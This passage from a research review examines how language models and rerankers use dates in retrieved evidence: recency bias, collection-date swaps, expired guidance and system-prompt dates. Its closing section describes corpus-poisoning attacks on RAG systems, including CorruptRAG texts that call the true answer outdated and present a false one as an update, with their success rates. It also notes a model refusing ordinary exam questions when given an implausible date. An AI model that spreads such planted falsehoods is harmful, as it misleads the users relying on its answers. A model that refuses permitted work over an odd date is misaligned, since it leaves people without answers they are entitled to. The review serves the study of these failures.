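The newest of the seven models also dates from 2024, and rerankers have improved since. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tested several models at reordering academic papers, though it did not vary dates. The most recent model, Claude Fable 5.1, did best, while weaker models helped little and sometimes made the order worse than in the first search. If much of the movement in the 2025 experiment was instability, stronger models should show less of it, but a real preference for newer dates could remain, as Vishwakarma and colleagues' results for GPT-5.2 suggest.

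### Rerankers and facts that have changed

An and colleagues instead used questions for which the newest information is correct. They searched Wikidata for facts that had changed since January 2020 and matched each value to a version of the Wikipedia page from when that value was correct. They then checked automatically that the page's summary box listed the right value.

One question, set at the end of August 2025, asks for the most recent club of the footballer Jeredy Hilterman. The correct passage comes from a July 2025 version of his page and describes him as a forward for Arminia Bielefeld. A competing passage from March 2022 is out of date but contains more about his clubs, including his debut, a two-year contract with Emmen and a move to NAC Breda.

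Each of the 3,658 questions has a "most recent" form and a present-tense form, and comes with one correct passage and 50 wrong ones. The wrong passages include sections of the current page that lack the answer, passages from older versions of the page, and similar passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. An and colleagues kept the 50 that an automatic measure rated closest to the question. The majority choice of three human annotators matched the intended passage for 98.5% of 200 sampled questions.

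They tested 19 rerankers and scored them by mean average precision. A question with only one correct passage scores 100 if that passage ranks first, 50 if second, 33 if third, and so on. Random order would average about 9.

The benchmark also reports the obsolete ratio, which is the share of outdated passages among all the wrong passages that a reranker places above the correct one. The other wrong passages are current but unhelpful.

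| Reranker | Score, "most recent" wording | Score, present tense only | Obsolete ratio, by wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| IncontextReranker | 24.0 | 24.3 | 90.9% / 91.2% |
| RankGPT with GPT-3.5 | 33.0 | 28.2 | 88.0% / 90.6% |
| RankZephyr | 41.7 | 40.7 | 89.6% / 90.7% |
| RankGPT with GPT-4o | 49.5 | 48.2 | 90.4% / 91.3% |
| gte-multilingual-reranker-base | 55.1 | 61.7 | 84.5% / 85.8% |
| jina-reranker-v2 | 61.1 | 62.9 | 91.8% / 91.3% |
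| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 66.3 | 58.5 | 95.7% / 98.3% |

The rerankers often failed to put the current passage first, although some came close. GPT-4o's score is about what it would get by always placing the correct passage second, and it ranked that passage in the top five for 98.9% of the questions with "most recent" wording. A RAG system that passes GPT-4o's top five passages to a reader model would therefore nearly always include the correct one, but often below outdated passages, and the reader model would have to choose among them.

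The obsolete ratio ranges from 84% to 98%, so most of the errors are outdated passages. An and colleagues read this as evidence of a strong bias towards older passages that match the question well. This conclusion goes too far, because they do not report what share of the 50 wrong passages is outdated. That share may be high, since a current page has a limited number of sections, while older versions and the 2018 copy can supply many passages. If it is 90%, a reranker unaffected by dates would have an obsolete ratio of about 90% without preferring old passages to new ones of equal relevance.

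Qwen3-Reranker-8B scored almost eight points higher when the question explicitly asked for the most recent fact, but 13 of the 19 rerankers scored lower with that wording than with the present tense alone. So for most of them, asking for the "most recent" fact did not get them to compare dates.

### How both results can hold

In *FRESCO*, An and colleagues attached a timestamp to every question and every passage. The difference between their results and those of Fang and colleagues, who used a conspicuous date label, therefore cannot be explained simply by rerankers overlooking dates buried in ordinary text. The rerankers in *FRESCO* also do not seem to have overlooked the timestamps completely. In a sample of 1,000 questions, the passage's timestamp received 31.7% of Qwen3-Reranker-8B's attention to the question and passage just before its verdict. This is a large share for one short string,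 although attention is only a rough guide to influence.

Fang and colleagues tested whether adding dates changes a ranking, while An and colleagues tested whether the correct passage ranks first. Suppose a reranker scores the text of an outdated passage at 8 and that of the current one at 5, then adds 1 for the newer date. The outdated passage still wins by 8 to 6. If the outdated text had scored 7.5 and the current one 7, the same bonus would have reversed their order. A modest preference for newer dates can therefore reorder passages with close scores and still be too weak to move a detailed, outdated passage below the current one. The small size of the year shifts fits this explanation.

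The dates also differed in position, format and spacing. Fang and colleagues put plain dates at the start of the passages, 45 years apart in every pair. *FRESCO* puts machine-style timestamps such as "2025-07-03T18:10:09Z" at the end, and the competing versions of a page are often only a few years apart. A wide gap or a readable label may have more effect, but neither team varied either. An and colleagues never removed the timestamps, so their scores do not show how much the rerankers used them.

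A model whose rankings change more when dates are added is evidently not necessarily better at using dates. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, adding dates changed GPT-3.5's rankings more than GPT-4o's, but GPT-3.5 was much worse than GPT-4o at finding the current passage in *FRESCO*.

### Changing the instruction

An and colleagues propose rewriting the reranker's instruction without changing the reranker itself. The default instruction for Qwen3-Reranker-8B, "retrieve relevant passages that answer the query", doesn't mention time. Another language model starts with this instruction, critiques it using questions the reranker got wrong, and proposes new versions. It also combines instructions that succeed on different questions. After each round, the search keeps up to four instructions that no other candidate beats on both changing and unchanging facts. For the unchanging facts, An and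 colleagues gave existing questions and passages random timestamps, so the dates carried no information.

| Instruction for Qwen3-Reranker-8B | Score on changing facts | Score on unchanging facts |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 62.4 | 60.9 |
| Version that most favours changing facts | 79.2 | 59.4 |
| Version that most favours unchanging facts | 68.9 | 62.3 |

The first new instruction is to look for the latest data as of the question's timestamp and filter out outdated information. It raises the score on changing facts by a relative 27% but lowers the score on the others by 1.5 points. The second improves both scores. Since rewording alone produced these gains, Qwen3-Reranker-8B must be able to use timestamps, and part of its original failure came from an instruction that mentioned only relevance. Fang and colleagues' prompt also mentioned only relevance.

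*Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026) sorts information into three groups: what models use unprompted, what they use only when prompted, and what they ignore either way. Timestamps in *FRESCO* seem to fall between the first two groups. *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* links these differences to training. Predicting text requires a model to reason about dates, for example to continue "In 2019, the president was", but has never required it to judge how reliable a source is.

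Better instructions have limits. The same search raised the score of a reranker built on the small Llama 3.2 3B from 15.5 to only 22.3 on changing facts. In *When Old Facts Return* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model told to favour recent, relevant statements could still select the wrong value, and sorting statements by when the system stored them could make the results less relevant. *Do Retrieval Ranking Models Capture Event Order?* (2026) examines a related skill, finding texts in which events happen in a given order, and reports that instructions did not consistently improve it. Some engineers instead build rerankers that score time separately from the text, as in *Q-TIE* (2026).

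## Experiments that change collection dates and other background dates

Changing collection dates is a cleaner test of bias than changing publication dates. When a model is given the revision date of each version of a page, the date a crawler fetched the copy adds no information about which version is current. Oh and colleagues changed only the collection dates, and five models switched to outdated answers on a large share of the questions.

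### Two copies of one page

One of the questions asks which team Jordan Harris, the ice hockey player from the earlier example, plays for as of 16 July 2025. The prompt contains excerpts from the Columbus and Boston revisions of his Wikipedia page, each with its true revision date and a collection date that the experimenters chose. They compared two prompts that differ only in the collection dates:

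| Prompt | Columbus revision, written 30 August 2024 | Boston revision, written 8 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Newer revision has the question date | Collected 17 July 2025 | Collected 16 July 2025 |
| Older revision has the question date | Collected 16 July 2025 | Collected 17 July 2025 |

The correct answer is Boston both times, because the Boston revision is the latest one written by 16 July, regardless of when a crawler saved it. The prompt defines both date fields and includes a note that a fetch can happen after the revision. The Boston revision also lists Columbus among Harris's former teams.

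The main test covers 595 Wikipedia pages, with questions from DynaQuest, a benchmark of facts whose answers changed between two dates. The five models are all downloadable, and none reasoned at length before answering. Each model received every pair of revisions in both orders. An answer counted as correct only if it matched one of the benchmark's accepted forms, ignoring details such as capitalization and punctuation.

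### How far the answers moved

On the 595 pages, accuracy fell by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points when the question date was on the older revision instead of the newer one. The share of answers that matched the outdated answer rose by almost as much, 37.6 to 49.8 points, so the models were mostly switching to the outdated answer rather than failing to answer.

Oh and colleagues repeated the swap on 128 other pages and added a version of the prompt without collection dates. The first four columns of figures below come from that repeat.

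| Model | No collection dates | Newer revision has the question date | Older revision has the question date | Fall in points, 128 pages | Fall in points, 595 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.3% | 64.5% | 26.2% | 38.3 | 40.1 |
| Phi-4 | 46.9% | 50.0% | 7.0% | 43.0 | 47.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 60.9% | 64.1% | 16.4% | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 68.4% | 67.6% | 27.0% | 40.6 | 37.6 |
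| Qwen2.5 72B | 71.5% | 73.4% | 20.3% | 53.1 | 48.8 |

Compared with showing no collection dates, putting the question date on the older revision lowered accuracy by 35 to 51 points, while putting it on the newer revision changed accuracy by about three points at most.

A model might give an old answer because it learned it in training. To rule this out, Oh and colleagues wrote 128 pairs of records about invented organisations. In these records, for example, a company moves its headquarters from one city to another. Without collection dates, the models answered 96.9% to 100% of the questions correctly. Swapping the dates lowered accuracy by 92.2 to 95.7 points. Qwen2.5 72B, for instance, fell from 99.6% to 7.4%.

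Accuracy falls more on the invented records than on Wikipedia, partly because it started near 100% and had further to drop. The invented records also lack clues like the list of Harris's former teams, though nobody has tested whether such clues reduce the drop.

### Attraction to the question date

These results do not show a preference for the newest date. In the harmful version of the Harris prompt, the outdated revision has the earlier collection date, so a model that believed the revision with the latest collection date would have answered correctly.

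A preference for the earliest collection date would fit the main test, but a further experiment counts against it. On 497 of the pages, Oh and colleagues used the question date and the day before it, so that the copy with the question date was now the later one. Accuracy still fell by 29.0 to 39.6 points when the older revision had the question date. Qwen2.5 72B's results on these pages show the pattern:

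| Older revision collected | Newer revision collected | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Day before the question date | Question date | 76.6% |
| Question date | Day before the question date | 44.4% |
| Question date | Day after the question date | 27.9% |
| Day after the question date | Question date | 77.5% |

The models did badly whenever the older revision had the question date, whether that was the earlier or the later of the two dates. But for three of the five models, performance fell by 12 to 18 points less when the other date was earlier than the question date.

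Accuracy still fell by 31.6 to 53.1 points when the question gave its date in words ("January 16, 2025") and the collection dates stayed in the form "2025-01-16", so the models were not just matching identical strings of characters. For most of the models, a nearby date was enough to lower accuracy. When the older revision had a collection date a day after the question's date and the newer revision had one a week after, accuracy fell by 28.2 to 38.9 points for four models but changed by only 1.2 points for Qwen2.5 7B.

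The effect nearly disappears when both collection dates are about six months to two years after the question. Swapping two dates a week apart in that range changed accuracy by at most 2.7 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

One possible explanation is that the models treat collection dates like revision dates, for which the right rule is "use the latest version available on the question date." Applied to collection dates, this rule gives the wrong answer in the two middle rows of the table and the right answer in the other two. It gives no preference when both dates fall after the question. Qwen2.5 7B's results fit this rule, although they would also fit a match with the question date. The other four models must also be doing something looser, since nearness alone affected them. Oh and colleagues did not test this explanation and make no claim about the mechanism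 inside the models.

Another of their tests does suggest that the meaning of a date field has little effect on the models. They gave both revisions the question date, instead of giving the older one a collection date close to when it was written. The five models' scores fell by 5.5 to 25.4 points. They fell by about the same amount, 7.6 to 25.4 points, when the prompt described the field as an administrative date unrelated to how fresh the page was.

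A preference for dates near the question date may also explain part of the apparent recency preference in other experiments. When Chiang and Lee swapped publication dates, the newer page was also the one dated closest to the present. Questions about a past year would separate the two explanations, because the date nearest to the question would no longer be the newest.

In live search, people mostly ask about the present. The harmful arrangement would occur there if a system fetched an outdated mirror today but used an older cached copy of the current page, because the outdated page would then have the later collection date. No one has measured how often that happens, so we can infer little about error rates in real products from the size of the drops in accuracy.

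### What reduces the effect

Telling the models to ignore the collection dates barely helped. Oh and colleagues added the instruction "Do not use retrieved_at to choose between source versions" and told the models to rely on the text and the revision date. The five models still lost 37.9 to 50.8 points, compared with 37.9 to 52.7 under the original prompt. In another version, the researchers told the models that both excerpts were archived revisions and that fetching an old one later does not update it. The models then lost 42.2 to 57.8 points, with Mistral losing 10.2 points more than before.

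Reasoning before answering greatly reduced one model's loss, but it does not always prevent a large loss. Oh and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 with its thinking mode on and off, keeping the other settings the same. The model lost 30.1 points with thinking off and 11.1 with it on. Of two other reasoning models, Ministral 3 14B lost 13.1 points and Nemotron 3 Nano lost 51.8, dropping from 65.2% to 13.5%.

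Two recent commercial models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did much better. On the 128 Wikipedia pages, GPT-6 Astra lost 1.2 points at high reasoning effort and 0.8 at low, while Fable lost 0.4 at high and 2.3 at low. None of these changes could be distinguished from zero. They were not relying on memory, since without the pages GPT-6 Astra answered only 21.9% of the questions correctly at high effort, and Fable 7.8%. Reasoning can't be switched off completely in either model, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning or something else about the models protects them.

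On the invented records, both models scored 100% at high effort under either assignment of dates. At low effort GPT-6 Astra lost 0.4 points, but Fable lost 14.1, which looks like a milder form of the same failure. The individual answers suggest otherwise. With the question date on the older record, Fable gave 256 answers:

| Fable's answer | Number |
|---|---|
| Exactly the current answer | 220 |
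| The current answer with extra text, without the old answer | 14 |
| Both the current and the old answer | 21 |
| Only the old answer | 1 |

The scoring rule marked 36 of these wrong, but 35 of them contain the current answer. The swap made Fable's answers longer and sometimes less definite, whereas with the dates the other way round it gave the bare answer every time. Fable gave the outdated answer alone only once, while the five downloadable models usually replaced the current answer with the old one.

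### The date in the system prompt

A date can also affect a model's answers when it is not attached to any passage. Two studies from late 2026 changed only the current date in the system prompt and asked questions whose answers do not depend on it, such as exam questions and mathematics problems.

*Dating the Model* tested nine downloadable models with dates throughout 2024. The gap between a model's scores on its best and worst dates reached 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, 14 on mathematics and 7 on programming. The average gaps across models were 2.5, 7.8 and 4.8 points. Since these gaps compare the extremes of a whole year, scores on two ordinary dates usually differ by much less. On one set of exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B's scores on its best and worst dates were 2.1 points apart, but the standard deviation across dates was about half a point.

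No date raised scores for models in general. If some dates did, two models' scores should tend to rise and fall on the same dates, but they were on the same side of their yearly averages on 51% of dates, about what chance would produce. The answers that changed were mostly ones in which the model had low confidence. Llama 3.1 8B gave its chosen answer an average probability of 42% on questions where the date changed its choice, and 84% on the rest.

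*The Date You Didn't Set* tested six models on four benchmarks and compared individual answers as well as total scores. Between two dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong, but the total score moved by a median of only 2.3 points because most of the switches cancelled out.

Moving the date by one day switched a median of 4.3% of the questions. Changing the batch size (the number of prompts processed together) switched 4.2%, even though the prompts stayed the same. Repeated runs with the same date and settings gave identical output, so the date change did cause the switches, but they may have nothing to do with time. Changing a few characters in the prompt slightly alters the model's calculations, which is enough to change a close decision.

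Very implausible dates can lower accuracy more. A search of dates in the years 0 to 9999 found some that caused significant drops, but only for the two Llama models. The worst was 17 January 3846, which lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on exam questions by 36.5 points. The model mostly refused to answer, and its refusals often mentioned that the year did not fit its knowledge cutoff. This suggests that it reacted to the date's meaning, but the day and month also mattered, since 14 July 3846 caused no loss.

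### Separating the effect of a date from the effect of any edit

Any experiment that counts changed answers needs the kind of control that Fang and colleagues' reranking test lacked. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show that without one, the raw count can misleadingly suggest gender bias. They switched the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers changed. When they instead left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence, 14.1% changed. The difference between the two figures was not statistically significant.

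Yang and colleagues recommend comparing an edit with another that changes about the same amount of text, because larger edits change more answers. When they paraphrased 5% of the text in a set of medical cases, 6% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to one question changed. Paraphrasing 60% of the text changed 14% of the answers. Replacing one date is a small edit, so a researcher should compare it with another small edit rather than a rewritten passage.

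Adding dates to passages that had none also changes their format. *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* separates the two effects by first converting passages into records with blank metadata fields, then filling in when each fact was valid. It scores answers from 0 to 1 by how many words they share with the correct answer. On MuSiQue, whose questions require a model to combine several facts, the blank records lowered the score by 0.078, and adding the dates lowered it by another 0.013. Without the test on blank records, the dates would have seemed responsible for the whole loss. On TempLAMA, which asks questions such as which team a player was on in a given year, the blank records made almost no difference, and adding the dates raised the score by 0.220.

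Oh and colleagues used similar controls. They replaced the collection date with a field describing how the crawler had obtained the page, and switching its value from "unknown" to "cache" changed accuracy by at most 1.5 points. They also tested the real collection date, 11 October 2026, which was the same for both revisions. Showing it lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 15.2 points compared with leaving out collection dates. But writing "unknown" in the date fields also lowered accuracy, by 1.2 to 8.6 points, and the further drop from the real date was not statistically significant for any of the five models. Much of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from the extra fields and their explanation.

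The main swap is much harder to attribute to general sensitivity. Both prompts contain the same two dates, so they have the same format and length. If the models were merely unstable, some answers would switch to the newer revision and others to the older one, and the switches would mostly cancel out, as they did in *The Date You Didn't Set*. Instead, accuracy fell by about 40 to 50 points and outdated answers rose by a similar amount. The changes of 0.4 to 2.3 points for GPT-6 Astra and Fable are small enough that an irrelevant edit could have caused them, so they are not good evidence that collection dates affect these models' answers on Wikipedia pages.

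*The Date You Didn't Set* examined 11 widely used evaluation tools and leaderboards and found that none fixes the current date in the system prompt by default. It also found 16 conference papers that ran models whose standard prompt template inserts the current date, and none of the papers reports that date. If an experiment on passage dates runs for several days, the current date in the prompt can therefore change without anyone recording it.

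## Experiments on whether models notice that evidence has expired

In most of the experiments so far, a model chose between two dated passages. A search can also return a single passage that was correct when written but is now out of date. The model can then check it only against what it learned in training. In 2026, Ahmed and colleagues tested cases where that knowledge is correct and found that one outdated statement still changed many of the answers. They call this "stale-document poisoning", although nobody has tampered with the documents.

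### One outdated statement against a correct memory

Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 reversals of official guidance: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. Each has a current answer and an older one that used to be correct.

The end of Chevron deference is a reversal of this kind. From 1984, US courts had to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, until the Supreme Court overruled the doctrine in June 2024. A 2019 legal guide that describes the doctrine was accurate when it came out, but its advice is now out of date.

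The experimenters first asked each question without any documents and kept only the ones the model got right, so questions it would have got wrong anyway were left out. For Qwen2.5 7B, this left 51 of the 87 medical questions. They then asked these again with the outdated guidance in the prompt and counted how many answers were no longer correct.

The "document" in these prompts is very short. The neutral version is one line with a year and the old recommendation. Another version calls the documentation "most current". Either can come with an instruction to follow the documentation if it conflicts with prior knowledge. The table gives the share of correct medical answers that each model lost.

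| Prompt | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral label | 37% | 30% |
| "Most current" label | 61% | 34% |
| Neutral label, told to follow the document | 75% | 66% |
| "Most current" label, told to follow the document | 76% | 66% |

With the neutral label, the instruction made each model get another 19 answers wrong and corrected none. But a model that repeats old guidance after being told to follow it may just be obeying, so the neutral figures of 37% and 30% are better evidence of a failure to notice that the guidance had expired.

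The "most current" label is a mild form of update framing. It made no detectable difference when the prompt told the models to follow the document, though about 50 questions per model could be too few to detect a moderate effect. Without that instruction, Qwen got 12 more answers wrong with the label, a significant increase, while Llama's small rise could be chance. The labelled version, unlike the neutral one, also puts "Recommended approach" before the guidance, so the increase may not be due to "most current" alone.

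General sensitivity to changes in the prompt is unlikely to explain most of these losses. When Llama was told to follow the neutrally labelled document, 32 of its 35 wrong answers gave the superseded recommendation. When the prompt contained current guidance instead, six models lost no correct answers and corrected 97% to 100% of their wrong ones, so they followed the document whether it was old or new.

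### Larger models and other subjects

The losses varied widely by subject. The figures below come from prompts that told the models to follow the document, though the prompt wording for GPT-5.5 is less certain.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
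| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 26% | 11% | 13% |

GPT-5.5 lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers (89%). The prompt is not specified in the appendix, but GPT-5.5 probably received the standard one, which included both the "most current" label and the instruction to follow the document. Its 89% should therefore not be compared with the neutral figures for the small models. Its software and policy figures are based on only 18 and 15 questions, respectively.

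In medicine, the larger Qwen and Llama models lost more answers than the smaller ones. The medical figures may be high because the models had learned recent medical changes less firmly. Without documents, 12 models answered 61% to 90% of questions about recent reversals correctly, compared with 88% to 100% for reversals settled years earlier. But GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the 87 recent questions correctly without documents and still lost most of those answers.

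### Comparing two dates and judging one

A model given the date a rule lapsed only has to check whether the question date is later, whereas a model given just an old document and today's date must determine whether the rule has changed since.

Chevron deference lasted 40 years. Under the odds model from the first section, a legal rule that changes about once in 40 years has an 88% chance of still holding five years after someone describes it, so an old date alone is a poor reason to reject the description. A benchmark made up entirely of reversals can't detect this mistake, because a language model that ignored every old document would never lose a correct answer on it. The same model would do badly where old guidance still holds and its own memory is wrong.

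In Ahmed and colleagues' main test, though, the model can use more than a date. If it knows about the 2024 ruling, a guide from 2019 does not contradict it, because each can be correct for its own time. The model only needs to recognize that the ruling came later.

Ahmed and colleagues separated the two problems in a further test with 50 reversals. They moved the question date from before the change to after it and kept the old evidence, the question and the answer options the same. For Chevron, this would mean asking about March 2024 and then about March 2025. In one version, the model saw only dates. In two others, it also saw a sentence or a table stating when the old guidance stopped applying.

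The researchers measured how much less often a model chose the old answer when the question was dated after the change than when it was dated before. A model that always switched correctly would score 100 points, and one that ignored the question date would score zero.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
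| Qwen2.5 72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

When the prompt stated the end date, Qwen 72B switched answers on all 50 items and Llama 70B on 47 or 50, depending on the format. With dates alone, Qwen switched on six items and Llama on seven. The smaller models often failed to switch even when the prompt stated the end date.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that large models can apply a stated limit but do not reliably infer one from ordinary dates. The low scores in the first column could also reflect gaps in what the models remember. To switch correctly from dates alone, a model has to know when the guidance changed as well as what the current rule is. For example, a lawyer may know that Chevron was overruled but be unsure whether that happened in 2023 or 2024.

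Judging a single old date is easier when people broadly agree on how fast something changes. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with conversations in which a model had already looked something up. When the user asked about it again after a delay, the model had to decide whether to answer from the earlier result or call the tool again. A share price goes stale in minutes, for example, but the Earth's radius doesn't. Human annotators decided which choice was better, and the experimenters kept the cases with clear agreement.

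Even with a timestamp on every message, none of the 18 models matched the annotators more than 65% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Timestamps made most models call tools more often, both when they should and when they shouldn't. When Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning, fewer than 4% of the traces contained a timestamp. A general reminder about elapsed time barely helped. Worked examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably, and training on such cases greatly improved small models. These are 2025 models, so newer ones may do better.

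Models spot expired evidence much more easily when they also see the document that replaced it. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked models to check answers that cited internet technical standards. They showed each model the titles, dates and abstracts of an old standard and its replacement, after removing any sentence in the abstracts that mentioned the replacement. Of 48 outdated citations, GPT-5.5 caught 46, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 43, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 37 and Gemma 4 26B caught 31. When the question had an earlier date, at which the old standard was still correct, Claude wrongly objected three times and the other models never did.

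In a pilot with half as many standards, Claude's catch rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 71 percentage points when it saw both texts, but by only 25 points when it saw the old text alone. This comparison doesn't test the effect of dates alone, because a replacement standard often repeats most of the old abstract. Every model also flagged some standards that a newer standard had amended but not replaced, and in each case the two titles were nearly identical.

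### What happens inside the model

Ahmed and colleagues used activation patching to study how a stated end date affects the answer. While a model reads a prompt, it computes a set of numbers, called activations, for each piece of text. The experimenters saved the activations for a question date before the change, then pasted them into a run of the same prompt with a question date after the change. This moved the model's preference back towards the old answer by as much as changing the date itself would have. Pasting in the activations for the document's own date, which was the same in both prompts, had almost no effect.

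The size of this effect is less impressive because the pasting took place at the first layer. Activations there still closely reflect the text, so pasting them does little more than retype the date. The later layers are more informative because they show the date's influence reaching the point from which the model produces its answer. In Qwen 72B, the activations at that point carried 54% of the effect by layer 59 and 90% by layer 75.

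The experimenters also picked out attention heads, which move information between parts of the text, in one layer of Llama 70B. These heads accounted for 39% of the effect of the date on whether evidence applied. They accounted for similar shares when the model only had to compare two dates (36%) or check a number against a threshold (35%). Llama thus seems to handle a stated end date partly with components it uses for comparisons in general.

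This analysis covers 20 items per model, all cases where the model had already switched its answer correctly. The models chose between fixed answers, and they may work differently when they write freely or have to infer that the evidence has expired.

### Noticing without acting on it

A model can recognise that guidance may be outdated and still repeat it. Ahmed and colleagues showed the small Qwen and Llama models the current and old versions of each medical recommendation in separate prompts. The researchers gave each version's date and the date of the question, and asked whether that version was current, superseded or uncertain.

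| Model and recommendation | Current | Superseded | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, up-to-date | 86 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, outdated | 10 | 1 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, up-to-date | 48 | 39 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, outdated | 0 | 87 | 0 |

Llama called every outdated recommendation superseded, but it also said this about 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen distinguished the two groups well, though it rarely used a stronger label than "uncertain". When the experimenters then told Llama to follow the outdated documents, it lost 35 of 53 correct answers, even though it had judged all of those documents superseded. Qwen lost 36 of 49 answers where it had called the document uncertain. The judgments and the answers came from separate prompts, and the second prompt required the models to follow the document, so they may have noticed that it was outdated and followed it because they were told to.

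*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar gap without such an order. It tests models on long conversation histories in which a user's later statement makes an earlier one out of date. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new flat in Portland. When asked directly about such a fact, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised that it had changed in 92% of cases. When a request took the old fact for granted, the model corrected the assumption in only 30%. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 35% and 2%. Both the old and new statements were in the prompt, so the models did not need to remember anything from training.

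*Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) reports comparable results for Bangladeshi customs rules, where each version stays correct for the period it covers. With the relevant documents in the prompt, the best of nine models gave the rule in force on a particular date 75% of the time. When the prompt opened with a confident statement of the wrong version, the best score fell to 28%. The drop may not come entirely from trust in the false opening, because the two tests used different questions and an answer with a wrong date usually scored zero.

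Since noticing that evidence has expired is not enough, a system could also keep outdated documents from reaching the reader model, for instance with a reranker that favours newer ones.

### When the older rule still applies

Without documents in the prompt, models can make the opposite mistake and apply a new law where an old one still holds. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, gave nine models the facts of Chinese civil cases decided between 2022 and 2024 and asked them to name the provisions that applied, in the right version. China's Civil Code took effect in 2021, but a dispute over a guarantee signed in 2016 usually still falls under the earlier law. All nine models scored above 70% on cases under the new code and below 25% on cases under the old law, mostly because they cited the new code in both.

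When shown a provision, the models identified which version of the law it came from 88% to 100% of the time, so their low scores on old-law cases were not simply due to ignorance of the old law. A reminder to consider when the events happened and whether the law applies retroactively raised GPT-5.4's score on these cases from 24% to 42% at high reasoning effort, though it gave no rule for choosing a version. Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum effort improved only from 1% to 11%.

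The models in Ahmed and colleagues' tests followed old guidance, while these models preferred new law, so a general preference for old or new rules cannot explain both results. A tendency to use whichever version is most readily available, in the prompt or in memory, without working out which one applies on the date in question, could explain both.

A model can decide whether a source is still valid by relying on a statement about its validity, but that statement can be wrong. Shah and colleagues added a line from an official-looking record to their prompts. When the record was correct, the models caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. They then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each model caught when it also saw both standards.

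| Model | No record | Record says "in force" | "No replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The models usually failed to flag the outdated citations, even when the record contained only the true statement that it listed no replacement. The warning restored most of the correct detections for every model except Gemma. It also brought back false alarms about standards still in force, so the models seem to have gone back to relying on the texts instead of weighing them against the record.

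## Attacks that present false claims as updates

An outsider can deliberately mislead a model much as Shah and colleagues' incomplete record did, by writing that the true answer is out of date and offering a false replacement. Since 2025, security researchers have shown that one such text per question, added to millions of genuine ones, can make a RAG system give the false answer most of the time.

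### What an outsider controls

Suppose someone wants AI search engines to name Pryce, who has never held office, as the mayor of Eastmere. They can't change the model or the council's page, but they can publish their own page, edit an open wiki or upload a file to a shared document store. The attack works only if the retriever selects the false text and the reader model bases its answer on it rather than on the genuine texts retrieved with it. Researchers call this corpus poisoning and measure it by the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer.

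An attacker can make a text look new by forging its date field without changing its wording. This can work against systems that use dates in their calculations. The retriever in *Solving Freshness in RAG* (2025) scores each document by a weighted average of its similarity to the question and a recency score that halves each time a fixed period passes. If recency had a weight of 30%, forging today's date onto a very old page would add almost 0.3 points to a score out of 1. The forged page could then outrank a correctly dated page of the same age whose similarity score was 0.4 higher.

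The other way is to word the false claim as an update in the text. This wording reaches the reader model even if the system strips out every date.

Someone who writes a new false page doesn't need to forge its date, because the page is new. If they edit a wiki, the site itself records the date of the edit. A system that verified every date would still treat the false page as the most recent. The reader model is given the page's date but not the source's accuracy. In the odds model from the first section, that accuracy is close to zero, so the page's answer is almost certainly wrong however old the competing page is.

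### One text that calls the true answer outdated

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called CorruptRAG. Each planted text repeats the targeted question so that the retriever will find it, describes the true answer as outdated and wrong, and presents the false answer as confirmed by newer data. One version uses fixed wording, and in the other a language model rewrites that wording as smoother prose. The attacker has to know the question and its true answer, but doesn't need access to the inner workings of the retriever or the reader model.

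The researchers targeted 100 questions from each of three datasets: Natural Questions (Google searches answered from Wikipedia), HotpotQA (questions that combine several Wikipedia facts) and MS MARCO (Bing searches). Each dataset's collection holds between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts. The retriever passed five texts to the reader model, so a planted text usually appeared beside four genuine ones.

| Attack, limited to one text per question | Success rate across four GPT models and three datasets |
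|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, which supports the false answer without update framing | 48% to 83% |
| Prompt injection, which orders the model to give the false answer | 64% to 95% |
| CorruptRAG | 84% to 98% |

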